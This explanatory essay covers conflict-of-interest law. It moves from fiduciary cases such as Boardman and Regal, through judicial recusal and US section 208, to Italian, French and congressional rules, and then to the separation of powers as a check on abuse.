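Matthew Conaglen argues in *Fiduciary Loyalty* that the fiduciary rules protect the performance of a trustee's other duties, such as investing with care, getting a good price and following the terms of the trust. A trustee is likely to do these things worse when he has something to gain from doing them badly, so the rules keep him away from such situations. In *Keech* the duty at risk was to press the landlord for a renewal. As Wilde summarises Conaglen's view, the principal need not identify a particular conflict, because a profit made from a fiduciary position is likely enough to have involved one.

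On this account, a fiduciary who has performed every duty honestly and perfectly may still be liable, because the rule concerns the risk. But the account also suggests that the rule has no purpose when the profit could not have endangered any duty, which makes *Boardman* hard to explain. The trust could not buy the shares without a court's permission. The duty most plausibly at risk was Boardman's duty to advise the trustees if they asked whether a court would let them buy, and even one of the judges who found against him called that a remote possibility. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, would have required "a real sensible possibility of conflict". Lord Leggatt defends the decision on the different ground that Boardman had exploited information which belonged to the trust. He notes that owning the shares aligned Boardman's interests with the trust's.

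Irit Samet and Remus Valsan are more concerned with how self-interest affects the judgment of well-meaning people. Samet, in *Guarding the Fiduciary's Conscience* (2008), argues that fiduciaries can deceive themselves into believing that what suits them also suits the principal. Valsan argues that a fiduciary's central task is to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf, and that self-interest makes that judgment unreliable in ways that neither the fiduciary nor a court can measure. The idea is old in English law. In 1894 a judge remarked that when a man has money at stake, "his mind is naturally warped in favour of his own interest". The experiments on biased judgment address how strong this effect is and whether people can correct for it.

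If Samet and Valsan are right, the rule is meant for the honest fiduciary. His sincerity proves very little, since a biased person would be just as sincere. Like the road official, he may not notice his bias, but he can tell when he is about to make a profit, and he should ask for consent then.

A trustee's bias may have harmed the principal even if the principal ended up richer, as *Regal* shows. The directors decided that the company could afford only £2,000 and that they would not guarantee the rent. These decisions created the gap that they then filled with their own money. Both may have been correct, but a board with nothing to gain might have looked harder for the other £3,000, in which case Regal would have owned all the shares and made all the profit. No court could say for certain whether that would have happened, and the directors probably couldn't either.

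### Should the honest trustee have a defence?

John Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, thinks trust law is too strict with trustees. Under the *no further inquiry rule*, the American version of the no-conflict rule, a beneficiary can cancel a deal between the trustee and the trust without showing that it was unfair, and the trustee may not defend it on its merits. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) proposes what he calls a modest fix, in which the law would still presume such a deal improper but let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving that he made the deal prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

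His main argument is historical. When courts settled on the strict rule some two centuries ago, the equity courts that supervised trusts were very bad at finding facts, so they had good reason to prefer rules that required little fact-finding. Procedure has improved greatly since then. Trustees also keep better records and must disclose more, which makes wrongdoing harder to hide.

Langbein also argues that conflicts are everywhere and that many do no harm. A dentist who recommends a thousand-dollar gold crown will profit from fitting it, yet nobody bans dentists from treating the decay they find. Even trust law now has many exceptions. For example, a bank that acts as trustee may deposit the trust's cash with itself. A trustee can also ask a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance. The court then considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest, which the strict rule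 bars courts from considering after the deal is made. American company law once had the same strict rule but replaced it with one that regulates conflicts instead of prohibiting them.

The self-deception argument weakens this proposal less than one might expect. Better procedure can help a court uncover a trustee's emails but not his unconscious motives. But Langbein's defence depends on whether the deal was good, and a court can sometimes judge that without knowing why the trustee made it. This is fairly easy when there is a market price, as with a bank deposit. It is much harder with a family business or a plot of land, where a fair price could lie anywhere in a wide range and the trustee knows more about the asset than anyone else.

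Melanie Leslie, a trusts scholar at Cardozo School of Law, replied to Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005). She argued that beneficiaries cannot easily monitor their trustees, and that allowing trustees to defend a deal as fair would make holding them to account slower, more expensive and less certain. A trustee with a good deal in mind can already get the beneficiaries' consent or a court's approval beforehand.

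Suppose a trustee makes $300,000 by dealing with the trust, and a lawsuit would cost the beneficiary $100,000 that she cannot recover. If the strict rule gives her a 95% chance of winning, she can expect $285,000 and will sue. If the new defence cuts her chance to 30%, she can expect only $90,000, less than the lawsuit would cost, and will not sue. Putting the burden of proof on the trustee helps her only if the case reaches trial.

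This also weakens Langbein's point about advance approval. A trustee who asks beforehand has to disclose the deal, and somebody examines it before it goes ahead. If he can instead rely on a defence afterwards, he has to explain himself only if the beneficiary finds out and can afford to sue. The court might consider the same question in both cases, but it would hear about far fewer of the bad deals in the second.

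Langbein's argument about lost opportunities is stronger. He reads *Boardman* to mean "Thou shalt not create value for thy trust beneficiary" where the trustee might also benefit. This is an overstatement, because Boardman could have gone to the remaining trustee. But some principals are children or too numerous to consult, and a court may take months to approve a purchase that must be made within a week. In such cases the honest fiduciary's safest course is to do nothing, so the principal also loses the gain.

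*Rukhadze* gives little support to the historical argument. Lord Briggs observed that English courts had been asking but-for questions about ordinary damages for more than 140 years, so their refusal to ask them about a fiduciary's profits had "nothing at all to do with forensic difficulty". That is not quite consistent with his own worry about facts that only the fiduciary knows, which is a worry about proof. The trial can also be read either way. The judge did work out what the parties would probably have agreed, as Langbein would expect. But it took her two trials, with judgments in 2018 and 2022, and the parties spared no expense and fought, in her words, with "utter commitment, verging on venom". Most beneficiaries could not afford such an inquiry.

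The decision does not count against Langbein's actual proposal, because the defendants took a contract that their principals were trying to win and so would have failed his test as well. Lord Leggatt said that a request to overturn *Regal* and *Boardman* would deserve serious consideration if a fiduciary had acted honestly and in his principal's interest, had made the principal a profit it could not otherwise have had, and could do so only by investing his own money. According to *Accounting for Profits*, the request would be highly unlikely to succeed even then. Until a court decides otherwise, a solicitor in Boardman's position should get the informed consent of every trustee before he buys any shares.

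## Why must judges and officials step aside before doing anything wrong, and which countries wait for proof?

A trustee who wants to keep a profit can ask the beneficiaries for permission. A judge or official acts for the public, which cannot meet to give permission, so the law usually requires her to hand the decision to someone else.

### The mayor's twelve dollars

The rule for judges comes from an old maxim that no one may be a judge in their own cause. English courts applied it strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. One of the Lords added that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him.

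The leading American case involved much less money. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people from anywhere in the county for liquor offences. In less than eight months of 1923, the court of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people near Cincinnati, collected more than $20,000 in fines. The state took about $9,000, and the village and its officers kept the rest. The mayor convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100, and received $12 in costs that he would not have received for an acquittal. Such payments brought the mayor about $100 a month on top of his salary.

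In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), Ohio argued that a sum as small as $12 was unlikely to sway anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some mayors would not let it affect them, but held that a trial is unfair if the arrangement "would offer a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to forget how much proof a conviction requires. Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to this temptation. The strength of the evidence against Tumey didn't matter either, since even a guilty man is entitled to an impartial judge. An inquiry into the mayor's motives would have achieved little anyway, because if the evidence was good, he would have convicted whether or not he wanted the $12.

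Later cases extended the test well beyond a judge's personal financial gain. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a mayor because the fines he imposed went into a town budget for which he was responsible, even though he kept none of the money. In 1986 it applied the test to an Alabama judge who cast the deciding vote to uphold a large damages award while he was the plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit. *In re Murchison* (1955), which involved no money, held that a judge who had decided that two people should face contempt charges could not then try them himself.

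### A judge elected with a litigant's money

The maxim is harder to apply when a judge has nothing to gain from the case but has reason to be grateful to one side. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a competitor, and his companies. Massey was going to appeal, and the state was about to hold an election for its highest court. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed a challenger, Brent Benjamin. He gave Benjamin's campaign the legal maximum of $1,000, gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that supported Benjamin, and spent just over $500,000 on advertisements and letters of his own. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

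Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw from the appeal. Benjamin refused each time, saying he had seen no objective evidence of bias. He twice joined a three-to-two majority that threw out the verdict.

In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Brent Benjamin, a justice on West Virginia's highest court, should have stepped aside from Massey's appeal because the company's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had spent heavily to help elect him. Nobody had alleged a bargain between the two men, so a bribery charge would have failed. The majority did not question Benjamin's belief in his own fairness, and said it did not need to decide whether he was biased. It considered how large Blankenship's spending was compared with the rest of the campaign, its apparent effect on the result, and its timing, since anyone could foresee that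 the winner would hear Massey's appeal. The majority compared Blankenship to a man who chooses the judge in his own case. Caperton, the opposing party, did not have to prove that the money had won the election.

Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought a "probability of bias" far too vague for judges to follow, and listed forty questions the majority had left open, beginning with how much money is too much. Justice Scalia expected lawyers to use the new rule as another litigation tactic. Their objections had some force, because judges must decide when a contribution is disproportionate, while the mayor's $12 was a fixed fee that anyone could look up. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that states could settle most disputes with their own stricter codes.

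A stricter rule can also be clearer. A federal statute requires judges to withdraw from a case if they have any financial interest in a party, even a single share of stock, so nobody needs to estimate how much that interest would tempt them.

Even strict rules have an exception for cases in which every available judge has the same interest. In 1920 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could tax the salaries of federal judges already in office. No federal judge was without a salary, so the justices heard the case and ruled in the judges' favour. Benjamin's case shows another weakness of the maxim in practice, because the person who ruled on whether he was too biased to sit was Benjamin. (Vermeule argues that constitutions often depart from the maxim, sometimes for good reasons.)

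### Who has to step aside under section 208

The main American rule for executive branch officials is section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which would have barred the road official from awarding the contract. It also covers staff of independent agencies, directors of the regional Federal Reserve banks and part-time advisers. Anyone covered can "participate" by recommending, advising or investigating as well as by deciding, so an engineer who only commented on the three bids could commit the offence if his part in the award was substantial.

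The matter must also be "particular". Contracts, applications, claims, arrests and rules aimed at a single industry all count, but a policy that affects the whole economy generally does not. An official who owns shares in a truck maker may therefore work on a general change to income tax, but she may not help write emission limits for trucks. Similarly, an official with shares in an AI company may not decide whether that company gets a licence. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

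The statute has four exceptions:

- The person who appointed the official may decide that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. She has to disclose it fully and get the decision in writing before she acts.
- The federal ethics office may exempt whole classes of minor interests. It has done this for holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter.
- An outside expert on an advisory committee may take part if the government's need for her outweighs the potential for a conflict.
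- Certain interests that Native Americans hold by birthright do not count, unless the matter concerns those interests specifically.

The first exception resembles the informed consent that a fiduciary can get from his principal, but here the consent comes from a superior who is himself another agent of the public. The superior may care more about keeping a capable colleague on urgent work than about the risk. The statute partly addresses this by requiring the agency to give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks.

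The largest gap in section 208 is that it doesn't cover the President, the Vice President, members of Congress or federal judges, because a neighbouring section excludes them from the definition of officers and employees. Judges have their own statute. For the others, stepping aside is difficult because it works only if someone else can take over. A colleague can easily finish scoring the road bids, but nobody can veto a bill in the President's place, and a senator who sits out a vote leaves her state with half its representation in the Senate.

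This explains why Congress did not make them step aside, but not why they may keep the shares, since a president who sold his shares would not need a substitute.

### A contract that fell without proof of corruption

The best-known case on this kind of rule arose from the Eisenhower administration's negotiations in 1954 with Dixon-Yates, a group of private utilities, to build a plant that would supply power for the Atomic Energy Commission. Adolphe Wenzell, an unpaid part-time adviser to the government in the negotiations, was still a vice president of First Boston, an investment bank that stood to profit by arranging the project's finance.

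The plan caused a political row, partly over Wenzell, and the government cancelled the contract in 1955. The Mississippi Valley Generating Company, which the utilities had set up to build the plant, sued for its costs. It won $1,867,546 in the Court of Claims, where the majority thought that no improper motive had influenced anything Wenzell did. A dissent in that court's decision, *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States*, argued that the contract was unenforceable even if the majority was right about his motives.

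The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the dissent, by six votes to three, in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961). Chief Justice Warren read the law then in force, an older version of section 208, as setting an objective standard that an official could breach without any corruption. He wrote that even a well-meaning person's judgment may suffer when his own finances are at stake. The contract was "infected by an illegal conflict of interest", as Time reported, and the company lost the whole award, regardless of whether the government had got a good price.

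Wenzell's superiors had known about his job at the bank and let him carry on. Warren held that this was no defence, because the statute gave them no power to excuse him. When Congress replaced the statute with section 208 in October 1962, it gave superiors that power, but only if they used it in writing and in advance.

The decision also gave companies a reason to enforce the rule themselves. Wenzell could have gone to prison, but the company contracting with the government lost the $1.9 million. After 1961, a firm bidding for government work had good reason to ask who was advising the government and who else was paying those advisers.

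### Preventing bad decisions and keeping public trust

Warren had two separate reasons for this strictness. The first was deterrence, because he wanted to stop self-interest from corrupting decisions. The second was public trust. He thought that democracy works only if people have faith in those who govern them, and that they lose this faith when officials behave in ways that arouse suspicion.

The deterrence reason and the public-trust reason can apply separately. Suppose an infallible auditor found that the road official had never let her shares affect a decision and never would, but could not publish his proof. Taking the file away from her would no longer prevent any bad decisions, but it would still protect public trust, because a losing bidder would know only that she owned a fifth of the winner. Now suppose she had hidden the shares so well that nobody would ever hear of them. Nobody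 would lose faith in the government, but the shares would be just as likely to bias her judgment.

One objection to the rule is that it removes honest people from work they would have done well. This is hard to answer if the reason for the rule is deterrence, but the public-trust reason does answer it. When the file goes to a colleague who owns no shares, a losing bidder has a reason to accept the result without knowing anyone's character.

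But the public-trust reason makes an official's duty depend on what other people think of her, and they may be wrong. Caperton's lawyers produced a poll in which over 67% of West Virginians doubted that Benjamin would be fair. Benjamin called it a "push poll", designed to plant the opinion it was supposed to measure, and warned that judging by appearances would invite innuendo and partisan manipulation. If suspicion alone could disqualify a judge, a rich litigant could remove one he disliked by calling her corrupt in paid advertisements.

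American law limits this danger in two ways. Under the constitutional test in *Caperton*, a court estimates the risk of bias from the facts, not from public opinion. The federal statute for judges covers appearances, but it requires a judge to withdraw only when her impartiality might *reasonably* be questioned. A poll could show only that people doubt her, so a court would still have to consider whether they have good grounds.

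### Italy's damage test

Some countries wait for much more than a reasonable doubt about an official's impartiality before they act. In July 2004 Italy passed Law 215, usually called the Frattini Law after the minister who sponsored it. The prime minister at the time was Silvio Berlusconi, whose family company controlled the country's largest private television group.

The law forbids members of the government from running a company or practising a profession while in office, but lets them keep owning a company. Like section 208, it tells them to abstain from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, but it defines a conflict differently. Unless the minister holds one of the forbidden posts, there is a conflict only if an official act, or a failure to act, has a specific and preferential effect on his assets or those of his close family *and* damages the public interest.

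Suppose the road official were an Italian minister who owned a fifth of the lowest bidder but did not manage it. The contract would benefit her firm, but the public would get the cheapest offer from a decent company. She would therefore have no conflict of interest under Italian law, although the same conduct would be a crime under section 208.

The damage test makes the duty to abstain nearly useless as a warning. An American official can check her shareholdings before a meeting and know that she has to leave the room. The Italian minister would have to predict whether her decision would harm the public. If she expected harm, she would presumably decide differently, and if she didn't, she would see no reason to abstain.

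Enforcement is also weak. The competition authority investigates and can fine a business that keeps profiting from the minister's act after a warning. But it can only report the minister himself to parliament, where the government normally has a majority.

A year later, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined the law in its *Opinion on the compatibility of the Laws “Gasparri” and “Frattini” of Italy* (2005). The Commission found that the law did little to prevent conflicts and left ownership largely untouched, and concluded that it was unlikely to have much effect on the situation in Italy.

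In 2021 an Italian parliamentary committee asked ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for advice on a draft to replace the country's conflict-of-interest law. The draft dropped the damage test and defined a conflict as a private interest that could jeopardise an office-holder's impartiality. OSCE/ODIHR's *Opinion on Draft Provisions on Conflict of Interest* (2021) still judged the draft better at dealing with conflicts already identified than at preventing new ones, and recommended that it expressly cover potential and apparent conflicts too. It also found it highly unusual to give this work to a competition authority.

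The draft left out local councils in towns of up to 100,000 people. OSCE/ODIHR objected that conflicts may be more common in small places, where people know each other well. Parliament did not pass the draft before the 2022 election.

### The French offence

France has gone furthest in the other direction. Since the Napoleonic penal code of 1810, it has been a crime for officials to take a private interest in business they supervise. The modern offence, *prise illégale d'intérêts* (unlawful taking of interests), carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000 or more. Unlike section 208, it applies to elected politicians, from village mayors to ministers.

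French courts have interpreted the offence very broadly. In 2008 the country's highest criminal court upheld the convictions of town councillors who had voted for subsidies to associations that they chaired. The councillors had made no profit, and the court held that it did not matter whether their interest conflicted with the town's. Nobody had to show that the subsidies wasted money. The councillors would probably not have been convicted under the Italian test.

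Mayors complained that the offence caught people who had done nothing wrong, and the French parliament has since narrowed it twice. Until 2021 the law covered "any interest whatever". An amendment in December 2021 limited it to interests that could compromise the official's impartiality, independence or objectivity, so a risk was still enough. Under a December 2025 law on the status of local politicians, the official must act knowingly, and the interest must actually alter her impartiality. If courts take the new wording literally, prosecutors will have to prove something new about her state of mind. The offence would then be considerably harder to prove, though it would still not require any damage to the public.

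Proof of intent already mattered when the accused was powerful. In 2023 a special court tried the French justice minister, Éric Dupond-Moretti, for opening disciplinary inquiries into magistrates with whom he had clashed as a barrister. The court found that he had a conflict of interest but acquitted him because he had not been sufficiently aware that he was committing an offence. Twelve of the court's fifteen judges were members of parliament.

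### Trading and owning shares in Congress

The United States is now debating the same choice for its own legislators. Members of Congress vote on laws that move share prices, and they often hear about events before the market does. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that they are subject to the ordinary law against insider trading, which forbids trading on important nonpublic information. It also requires them to disclose each trade within 30 days of learning of it, and no more than 45 days after it takes place. The Act therefore combines a harm rule with disclosure, but leaves members free to own and trade shares in companies they regulate.

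The harm rule is hard to enforce. In February 2020, while senators were receiving private briefings on the coronavirus, Senator Richard Burr sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million, about a week before the market began to fall. He said he had relied on public news reports. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2021 without charging him. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to show which of the many things he knew about the virus had led him to sell.

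A ban on trading or ownership would not require anyone to show that. Members have proposed several versions, and the main ones differ in which shares and people they cover.

| | Buying shares | Shares already owned | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Allowed, with disclosure | May keep, and sell with disclosure | Members of Congress, among others |
| Stop Insider Trading Act | Banned | May keep, and sell after at least a week's notice | Members, spouses, dependent children |
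| Wider Republican bill of December 2026 | Banned | May sell after at least a week's notice | The same, plus the President, Vice President and Supreme Court |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Banned | Must sell | Members, spouses, dependent children |

The House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act by 232 votes to 198 in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Republicans had added an unrelated requirement for voters to show photo identification. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 30 September, partly over that requirement and partly because they wanted a full ban that also covered the President. The vote was 53 to 47, short of the 60 needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*.

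House leaders tried again in early December without the voter rule, but had to withdraw the bill when some Republicans agreed with Democrats that it was too weak. They released the wider version on 4 December, and ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reported that a House vote was expected the following week. Members could still trade then as freely as they had since 2012.

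Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, called the narrower bill "cosmetic" because members could keep the shares they had, according to Freedom Bunker's *Speaker-In-Waiting Jeffries Is A ‘No’ On Banning Congress From Buying Stocks* (2026). The criticism has merit, because members can abuse their position both by trading on what they know and by voting for laws that help companies whose shares they own. A ban on purchases combined with notice before sales makes the first abuse harder but does very little to prevent the second. A senator who arrives with $1 million in defence shares has the same reason to vote for a larger defence budget whether or not she may buy more. Only a duty to sell removes that reason, and selling is her closest substitute for recusal because she can't easily step aside from votes.

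Democrats were also divided. Freedom Bunker reports that they had not settled whether their bill would force members to sell their stocks. They disagreed too over whether it should cover the President, and Zeteo's *Will Democrats Exempt Trump From a Stock-Trading Ban* (2026) explains why. A statute needs the President's signature unless Congress can override his veto, and Democrats see no chance that Donald Trump would sign a ban that applied to him. (Common Dreams' *'Put a Real Ban on the Floor If You’re Serious'* cites a Bloomberg estimate that he made more than 21,000 trades in 2025.) The House could ban trading by its own members on the first day of the session without anyone else's approval, but that rule would bind only them.

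### Why the rules differ

The simplest explanation, suggested by the dispute over Trump's signature, is that people write strict rules for others and lenient ones for themselves. Congress made it a crime for civil servants to decide matters they have a stake in, but exempted itself. Berlusconi's own majority wrote the lenient Frattini Law, which applied to him. The judges who decided *Tumey* were restraining a village mayor, whereas Justice Benjamin was deciding whether he himself should step aside, and he saw no reason to.

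Self-interest does not explain everything. French parliamentarians are subject to a stricter offence than section 208, although they have recently been weakening it. Some members of Congress have campaigned for years for a ban that would cost them money. And a president or a senator really is hard to replace, even if that also suits them.

Legal tradition may account for some of the difference. English judges developed the own-cause maxim over centuries and American courts inherited it, while France has had its offence since Napoleon. But legislators can abandon a tradition, as Italy's did. Italian criminal law owes a good deal to the French, and for most of the twentieth century it had a similar offence of taking a private interest in official acts. Parliament abolished that offence in 1990. It kept a narrower one, abuse of office, which could apply to officials who failed to abstain from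 matters in which they had an interest, but abolished that too in 2024.

Scandals seem to matter most for timing. Congress rewrote the conflict rules less than two years after the Dixon-Yates judgment, and the share sales of early 2020 revived the idea of a trading ban. After the 2026 midterm elections, ABC News reported that more than half of voters in an Associated Press survey said government corruption had been crucial to their vote. But public anger does not determine what kind of rule follows. Complaints that members of Congress were trading on secrets led to a harm rule with disclosure in 2012 and may yet lead to a ban on ownership. In Italy, public argument centred on the prime minister's own conflict of interest, and his majority controlled the reform.

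## How does dividing power prevent abuse?

Presidents and parliaments can seldom pass a decision to someone else, as the road official can, so constitutions restrain them by dividing power instead.

### Four protections for an awkward editor

Montesquieu, a French judge turned political writer, made the classic argument in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He observed that people who have power tend to abuse it until they meet a limit, and concluded that power had to check power. He distinguished the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes. Someone who holds the first two may pass a tyrannical law so that he can enforce it tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law can change it to suit the case in front of him.

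James Madison took up the argument in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the American Constitution. In number 47 he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people holding it were elected. By that definition, a kind ruler who held all three powers would be a tyrant even if he never abused them.

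Madison thought the three powers had to overlap partly, because a body with no part in another's work has no way of stopping it. Critics complained that the Constitution blurred the powers by letting the President veto bills and giving the Senate a say in appointments. Madison replied that Montesquieu had objected only to giving the *whole* of one power to whoever held the whole of another.

In Federalist No. 48, James Madison explained why written boundaries between the departments of government were not enough. Virginia's constitution required the three departments to be separate. But its judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and Thomas Jefferson complained that legislators had decided disputes that belonged to the courts. Madison called such clauses "parchment barriers". They resembled rules against harm that nobody was in a position to enforce.

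Suppose a president wants to jail a newspaper editor who has broken no law. Dividing power can protect the editor in four ways, each of which can fail independently of the others.

The simplest way dividing power prevents abuse is that an official who wants to abuse his power lacks some of the other powers he needs. To punish a writer for her articles, he needs a statute that makes them a crime, then a prosecution, then a conviction, and he controls only the prosecution. The legislature and the courts can protect her by doing nothing, so they needn't be brave.

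A leader can commit some abuses using only the powers he already has, such as ordering the police to arrest someone without charge. Other bodies then need the power to block him, for instance by ordering the detainee's release, refusing money for the police or removing the leader from office. These powers are called *checks and balances*. Unlike a simple division of tasks, they work only if someone uses them.

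For divided power to prevent abuse, the people who hold each part need a reason to resist the others. Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He expected a senator to defend the Senate's powers because his own importance depended on them. Madison also warned that if the legislature controlled the pay of the President and the judges, their independence would be "merely nominal". The Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's salary, or to change a president's during his term.

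The last protection is that the people who make rules do not judge whether they themselves have broken them. John Locke worried in 1689 that legislators who also enforced the law would exempt themselves from it. If someone else decides who has broken the law against seditious articles, a legislator voting for it has to consider that it might be applied to his own pamphlets next year. Like recusal, this keeps legislators from deciding their own cases. They can still write an exemption into the statute, as Congress did when it left itself out of section 208.

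### Designing for knaves

Madison assumed in his design that officials would pursue their own interests. David Hume had put this more bluntly in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), where he endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is "a knave" who seeks only his private interest.

Hume admitted that the maxim was false as a description of people, and thought it strange that it could still be true in politics. He attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. The fear of losing his neighbours' good opinion discourages a man from cheating alone, but he can count on his party's applause if he cheats on its behalf. Since an assembly decides by majority, it acts as badly as its majority does, even if many members are honest.

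The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the maxim in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They did not claim that most politicians are selfish either. One of their arguments is that damage grows faster than selfishness. Suppose the damage rises with the square of the share of a budget that an official diverts, so that diverting 10% does one unit of damage, 20% does four and 30% does nine. Two officials who each divert 20% do eight units in total. If one diverts 10% and the other 30%, the average is still 20%, but the damage is ten. A designer who plans for the average official will therefore underestimate the harm.

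They also argue that unchecked power is worth more to people who mean to exploit it, so such people will compete harder for it, and the proportion of them in office will depend partly on the rules.

Hume's maxim also applies to the people who check others' power. A judge who can stop a president could use that power to protect her friends, and a legislature could use its control of the budget to extort favours. Under the maxim, they should therefore be checked too, but it does not determine how to divide power.

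### Courts enforce the boundary before anyone is hurt

The best-known judicial statement of the preventive view is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Myers v. United States* (1926). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Brandeis replied that the framers had deliberately created friction between the branches, adopting the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power".

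*Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) shows how far a court will go to keep power divided. In 1987 a group of investors sued a Kentucky horse-breeding company, claiming it had defrauded them when it sold them shares. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court set a shorter time limit for such claims. The trial court dismissed the suit as too late, the investors did not appeal, and the judgment became final. A few months later Congress passed a statute requiring courts to reopen cases they had dismissed for this reason.

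It is hard to find an abuse here, since the investors had lost under a time limit that did not exist when they sued, and Congress was helping everyone in that position. The Court struck the provision down anyway, by seven votes to two, because it reopened final court judgments. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the separation of powers applies even when no one can point to a specific harm or risk of harm. He called it "a prophylactic device, establishing high walls and clear distinctions", and he thought that courts could not defend lower walls during a fight between branches.

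Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that this statute was invalid but thought Scalia's rule was stricter than necessary. He would have considered how narrowly Congress had targeted the law and whether it applied only to past cases, since those features make it more likely that legislators are favouring particular people. His approach would block fewer harmless laws. But a future Congress that wanted to rescue a donor from a lost lawsuit could present the rescue as a general reform, much as a dishonest trustee could misrepresent a self-interested deal under Langbein's proposed defence. Scalia's rule would block that law without requiring a court to detect its real purpose.

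### When one event captures every branch

Dividing power does not help much if a ruler who captures one body captures the others too. Suppose a ruler can stay in office illegally only if the legislature, the courts and the election authority all do what he wants, and he has a 20% chance of capturing each. If the three chances are independent, his chance of capturing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If capturing one always means capturing the others, his chance is still 20%.

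An event such as a landslide for his party could give the ruler control of all three bodies at once. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the separate 20% chances still apply in the other 90% of cases, his chance of capturing all three is 10% + 90% × 0.8%, or about 10.7%. That is more than thirteen times the original 0.8%. The risk to each body has risen from 20% to 28%, but this accounts for very little of the increase. If the separate chances fell just enough to keep each body's total risk at 20%, the ruler would still capture all three about 10.1% of the time.

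| Number of bodies | Chance of capturing all of them, if independent | Chance with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

If the risks are independent, each extra body cuts the danger by four-fifths. But if they share a common cause, the danger never drops below 10%, however many bodies there are. Making that cause less likely would then help more than adding a fourth body.

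In American government, the most important common cause is the political party, as the constitutional lawyers Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). Madison had expected politicians to identify with their branch, but national parties formed within about a decade and gave them something else to be loyal to. A senator whose re-election depends on the popularity of a president from her own party still has her constitutional powers, but she has little reason to use them to defend the Senate against him.

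Levinson and Pildes conclude that the United States has two systems of government and switches between them at elections. The branches compete roughly as Madison hoped when different parties hold the White House and Congress, but much of the rivalry disappears when one party holds both. They cite research showing that Congress gives the executive less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. One remedy they discuss is giving powers directly to the opposition, as Germany does by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament demand an inquiry.

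Party loyalty has limits. In 1974 the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to order President Richard Nixon to hand over his White House tapes, and three of those eight justices were his appointees. (A fourth appointee had recused himself because he had worked in Nixon's Justice Department.) The justices had jobs for life and didn't need a party's support to keep them. Staggered terms help for a similar reason, since a landslide election can replace only about a third of the Senate.

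### The price of three signatures

Bodies that can block an abuse can also block a good law. If a law needs the approval of three bodies, and each independently approves 90% of good laws, about 73% of good laws pass (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% if one body decided alone.

Suppose each body also approves a bad measure 30% of the time. One body would let through 30 bad measures out of 100, while three together would let through fewer than three. A government that faces as many bad measures as good ones therefore gives up about 17 good ones to avoid about 27 bad ones. It comes out ahead as long as the typical bad measure does at least three-fifths as much harm as a good one does good. (Vermeule calls constitutions that put the worst abuses first *precautionary*, and contrasts them with *optimizing* ones that weigh every risk.)

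If the three bodies belonged to one party and always voted alike, good measures would pass 90% of the time again. So when voters elect a single party to run everything, the bodies stop blocking one another's measures, which makes the government both more effective and less restrained.

### Britain's fused powers

Many democracies permanently accept less division of power in exchange for more efficient government. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot attributed the efficiency of the British constitution to the nearly complete fusion of executive and legislative power. The prime minister and most of the cabinet sit in the House of Commons and normally command its majority. If that majority passed a law against editors who criticized the government, no court could strike it down. In 1976 Lord Hailsham, a Conservative politician, called this system an "elective dictatorship".

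British government relies instead on elections and on conventions that ministers obey although no court enforces them. The Commons can also dismiss a government at any time by a majority of one, as it did in 1979, whereas Congress needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate to remove a president and has never done so. MPs who expect to lose their seats may also turn on their own leader. Liz Truss announced her resignation in 2022 after 44 days as prime minister, although her party still had a large majority. The motive to resist her came from within the governing party, where Levinson and Pildes's argument suggests it is least likely to arise.

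All of this depends on elections taking place, which Britain protects by law as well as by convention. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, can usually only delay a bill, but under the Parliament Act 1911 it can still block one that would extend a parliament beyond five years.

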